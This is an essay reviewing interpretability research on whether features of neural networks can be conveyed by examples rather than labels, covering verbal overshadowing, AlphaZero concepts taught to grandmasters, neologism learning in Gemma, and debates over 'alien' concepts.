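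Describing something in words may also make it harder to recognise, an effect psychologists call verbal overshadowing. In 1990, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Some participants then described the robber's face, while others did an unrelated task. Those who described the face were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick the robber out of a line-up.

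Many laboratories repeated the experiment in 2014, following a shared plan. The drop was 4 points when participants wrote the description immediately after the video and 16 points when they wrote it 20 minutes later. The effect seems to be real, though smaller than first reported and sensitive to timing. Describing a face could also make people more reluctant to pick anyone, so the effect may not be entirely a loss of memory.

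This is a reason not to ask people to label a feature before they judge new inputs. The effect on predictions could be smaller, though, because participants described the robber's face from memory, whereas an observer can keep looking at the examples.

### Teaching grandmasters without labels

A more ambitious test used AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in the program that human players might not have, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters from examples.

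To choose a move, AlphaZero explores possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers took the continuation it preferred and compared it with a worse one. Let z⁺ₜ be the network's internal state after t moves of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ its state after t moves of the worse line. They then looked for a direction v such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to T

where T is the length of the line. Among the directions that meet these conditions, the method minimises the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, which pushes most of them to zero. The number v · z is a feature in the broad sense that Choi and colleagues use. To narrow the choice further, the researchers added worse lines that branch off later in the game.

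Many of these directions represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers used two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. The researchers collected other positions in which AlphaZero's preferred line met the same conditions. They then took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves in these positions, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. They counted a concept as useful if this version improved more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter, including the requirement that the earlier version rarely chose the same moves before training, removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

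The second filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each direction from patterns in the network's internal states, using AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games separately. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which removed another 27.1 per cent. Passing this filter shows that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but some human player may still know it.

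All four grandmasters held or had held world championship titles. Each studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first solved puzzles without help, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculated continuations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. They never saw a label for a concept, but they saw more than positions, because the continuations showed how AlphaZero would carry out each plan.

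| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct solutions out of 52 (25 per cent) to 24 out of 51 (47 per cent). A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3. AlphaZero first put it on g5, so that Black would push a pawn to h6 to attack it, and then retreated to e3. The bishop ended up on the same square, but the pawn move had weakened the Black king's position, and White could later give up the queen for two lesser pieces and gain an advantage. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two out of four afterwards.

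The result is encouraging but fragile. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The players improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. For whole-number changes that match these counts and the reported average, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain could still be more than two standard errors above zero, but by a much smaller margin.

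The article describes no control group of players who took both tests without the lesson. The researchers divided the puzzles between the two tests at random, but with four puzzles per concept, the second set could easily have been less difficult. They acknowledge that the lesson may have primed the players to look for counterintuitive moves in general. Showing another group AlphaZero's continuations for unrelated puzzles would have tested this.

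The study also doesn't show that the concepts have no name. The researchers describe one as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", though they warn that any such label oversimplifies. The players also wrote down their thoughts at every stage, and one explained clearly why a quiet queen move was useful. The examples may have worked, but the researchers didn't test whether a grandmaster who read a careful description would have done as well.

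### Does a language model silently form a label?

An observer that sees only examples might turn the snippets into a phrase before it answers, even if it never writes the phrase down. Examples and labels would then be two ways of giving it the same thing. Alternatively, it might judge by resemblance or by some other calculation that no phrase sums up.

A researcher could investigate this by comparing four conditions on the same items:

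- The observer sees the examples and answers immediately.
- It sees the examples, writes a label and then answers.
- It sees the examples, writes an equally long text on something else and then answers.
- A fresh copy of the observer sees only the label that the original wrote.

The unrelated text matters because writing gives a language model more computation before it answers, whatever the words are about. If the immediate answers are more accurate than the fresh copy's, the model used something in the examples that it didn't put in the label. If both sets of answers are equally accurate and contain the same mistakes, the label may well describe what the model was doing, though it could still be a summary that the model produced only when asked.

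The existing evidence is mixed. Claude did far better on Jedryszek and Crook's easy protein latents once it had room to reason, but the earlier length limit had also cut off many of its answers.

Written reasoning can also make models less accurate. *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, a 2024 paper by Ryan Liu, Jiayi Geng and colleagues, tested language and vision models on six tasks that people do worse when they deliberate, including face recognition. Written reasoning clearly lowered accuracy on three of the six. The largest drop, about 36 points, came when models had to learn a hidden grammar from strings of letters and judge whether new strings followed it. That figure compares OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, with GPT-4o answering directly, so other differences between the models may explain part of the drop.

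A feature that depends on a subtle mixture of properties may resemble the hidden grammar more closely than a feature with a simple rule does. The effect of written reasoning could therefore differ between features, and an average over all of them could hide those differences.

### From examples to a new word

When a useful idea has no name, people sometimes invent one, as they did with "doomscrolling". In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim propose doing the same for the concepts that machines use. They argue that a good new word lets people avoid repeating a paragraph of explanation and combine the concept with words they already know.

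Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, taught new words to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. They adjusted only each new word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it. Each training example had a question, an instruction to give the kind of answer named by the new word, and a response of that kind, but no definition of the word.

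They did this for seven simple kinds of answer, such as flattering, wrong or one sentence long, with 2,100 training examples for each. They then measured how far the new word moved the model's answers from its usual behaviour towards the training examples. If the model's usual answer has 43 sentences and the training answers have one, a word that leads to 22 sentences has moved the answer halfway.

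The researchers also asked the model what each new word meant. It either gave synonyms or answered a longer questionnaire, whose answers a second model condensed into an instruction. The researchers checked these descriptions by putting them in the prompt in place of the new word.

| What the prompt contained | Average share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| The new word | 92 per cent |
| The long description | 83 per cent |
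| The best of several synonyms | 39 per cent |
| The first synonym | 25 per cent |

A paragraph of description therefore preserved most of what the model had learned from examples, but a single familiar word preserved much less. The loss also varied with the kind of answer. For answers that used the word "like" unusually often, the new word closed the whole gap, while the long description closed only 32 per cent of it. For wrong answers, the description had a stronger effect than the new word.

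Some of the synonyms, which Hewitt and colleagues call machine-only synonyms, worked on models but would mean little to a person. The model gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also shortened the answers of another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. Such synonyms complicate the use of models as observers, because a label could help a model predict a feature without explaining anything to a person.

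The researchers also trained a word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference answer. This concept has an exact definition, but a person reading two answers would have trouble applying it. Gemma produced such answers 28 per cent of the time with five examples in the prompt, and 67 per cent of the time with the new word. For short answers, examples in the prompt worked better, at 92 per cent compared with 74 per cent with a trained word. The comparison is uneven because the researchers trained the words on far more than five examples.

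The researchers began with a written description of each concept, so the experiment doesn't show that a new word can capture something indescribable. It also tested what the model wrote rather than what it could recognise. To adapt the method to features, a researcher could train a new word on snippets that do and don't activate a latent, ask the model to classify new snippets using the word, and then repeat the test with the model's own description in place of the word. If accuracy fell with the description, the model could recognise the pattern but hadn't described it adequately in ordinary language.

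Someone who hasn't seen the examples learns nothing about a feature from a coined name like "wug". Once a group of people have learned the word, they can use it to discuss the feature without going back to the snippets each time.

### Concepts with no human equivalent

People may be unable to recognise some patterns even from examples, because they can't grasp them at all. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call these alien concepts. A machine uses some concepts that a person doesn't have but could learn with effort or a good explanation. Alien concepts are the ones that remain incomprehensible.

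Ayonrinde and Jaburi set out a conjecture against the existence of such concepts, the principle of explanatory optimism. The strong form is that people could understand everything important about how such a system behaves, given enough time, good explanations and tools such as external memory. The weak form is that they could understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that interpretability research needs at least the weak form to be true, but they don't argue that it is.

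Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) take the possibility of alien concepts more seriously in *Xeno-Interpretability*. They use "xeno-representation" for something a model represents and uses that no human concept adequately matches. Part of their case is a counting argument. Finite descriptions are countable, meaning they could all be put in a numbered list. If a network had infinitely many possible internal states, there would be too many ways to divide those states into two groups for any such list, so some divisions would have no description.

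A real network has finitely many states, but there are still far more ways to divide them into two groups than there are short labels. N states can be divided in 2ᴺ ways, which is about 10³⁰¹ for 1,000 states. A label of 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can take at most 10⁸⁰ forms, so nearly all the divisions would have no label of that length.

However, nearly all these divisions are arbitrary and useless to a network. The code and parameters of a real network also give a finite description of any feature it computes. The counting argument therefore shows only that short descriptions are scarce, not that a network contains a feature with no description. Pierucci and colleagues accept that what trained models represent is an empirical question.

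They also argue that many methods start from a human idea, such as truth or refusal, and look for something in the network that matches it, so finding familiar concepts this way reveals little about what else the network contains. This is a fair point, but it applies less to sparse autoencoders, which don't begin with a list of human concepts. Even then, researchers often judge the resulting features by whether they can label them.

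Pierucci and colleagues propose three signs of a xeno-representation: researchers can find it repeatedly, changing it alters the model's behaviour, and attempts to say what it means remain weak or inconsistent. They don't report a confirmed case, but they illustrate the idea with an imaginary feature that is active on a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music and an exception that changes how a legal rule applies. The label "an expectation that turns out to be wrong" fits all three examples, but the feature might track something narrower.

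Inconsistent labels are the weakest of the three signs, because ordinary features have them too. Choi and colleagues' explainer, for example, wrote both good and useless labels for one such neuron. Comparing examples with labels would make the proposal stricter. If observers who had seen examples could tell the imaginary feature's cases from other disappointed expectations, and no label helped them do so, the feature would at least be a pattern that people recognise but can't yet describe. If even the examples didn't help, it would be a better candidate for an alien concept.

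The opposing view is that an unnamed feature is one that nobody has described well yet. Several results support this. He and colleagues repaired labels that had seemed reasonable but failed to predict anything. EleutherAI's latent for function words and punctuation looked random until someone examined its effect on the model's next word. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from the system's internal states, although it had never seen a human game.

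In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a 2023 preprint of the grandmaster study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues concluded that AlphaZero's extra knowledge was "ultimately not beyond human grasp". But they had kept only concepts that a weaker network could learn from examples, so the experiment can't show whether people could have learned any of the discarded candidates, some of which were noise or already familiar.

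Neither view is easy to refute, because people who believe that every feature has a description can always ask for one more attempt, and people who believe in alien concepts can always say that the latest description misses something. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim suggest a position in between, that a machine's concept often overlaps with a human one without matching it exactly. For example, a latent might seem to be about flowers but not activate on some of them. "Flowers" would then be an approximate name, and the practical question is how many wrong predictions it causes.

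A model may be able to learn a feature from examples even when people can't. After 50 passes through small sets of positions, AlphaZero's student version applied the concepts they illustrated as well as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 further steps of ordinary training. A network trained on a feature's examples could likewise learn to detect it in new text, and researchers could check its predictions against the real activations without understanding the pattern themselves.
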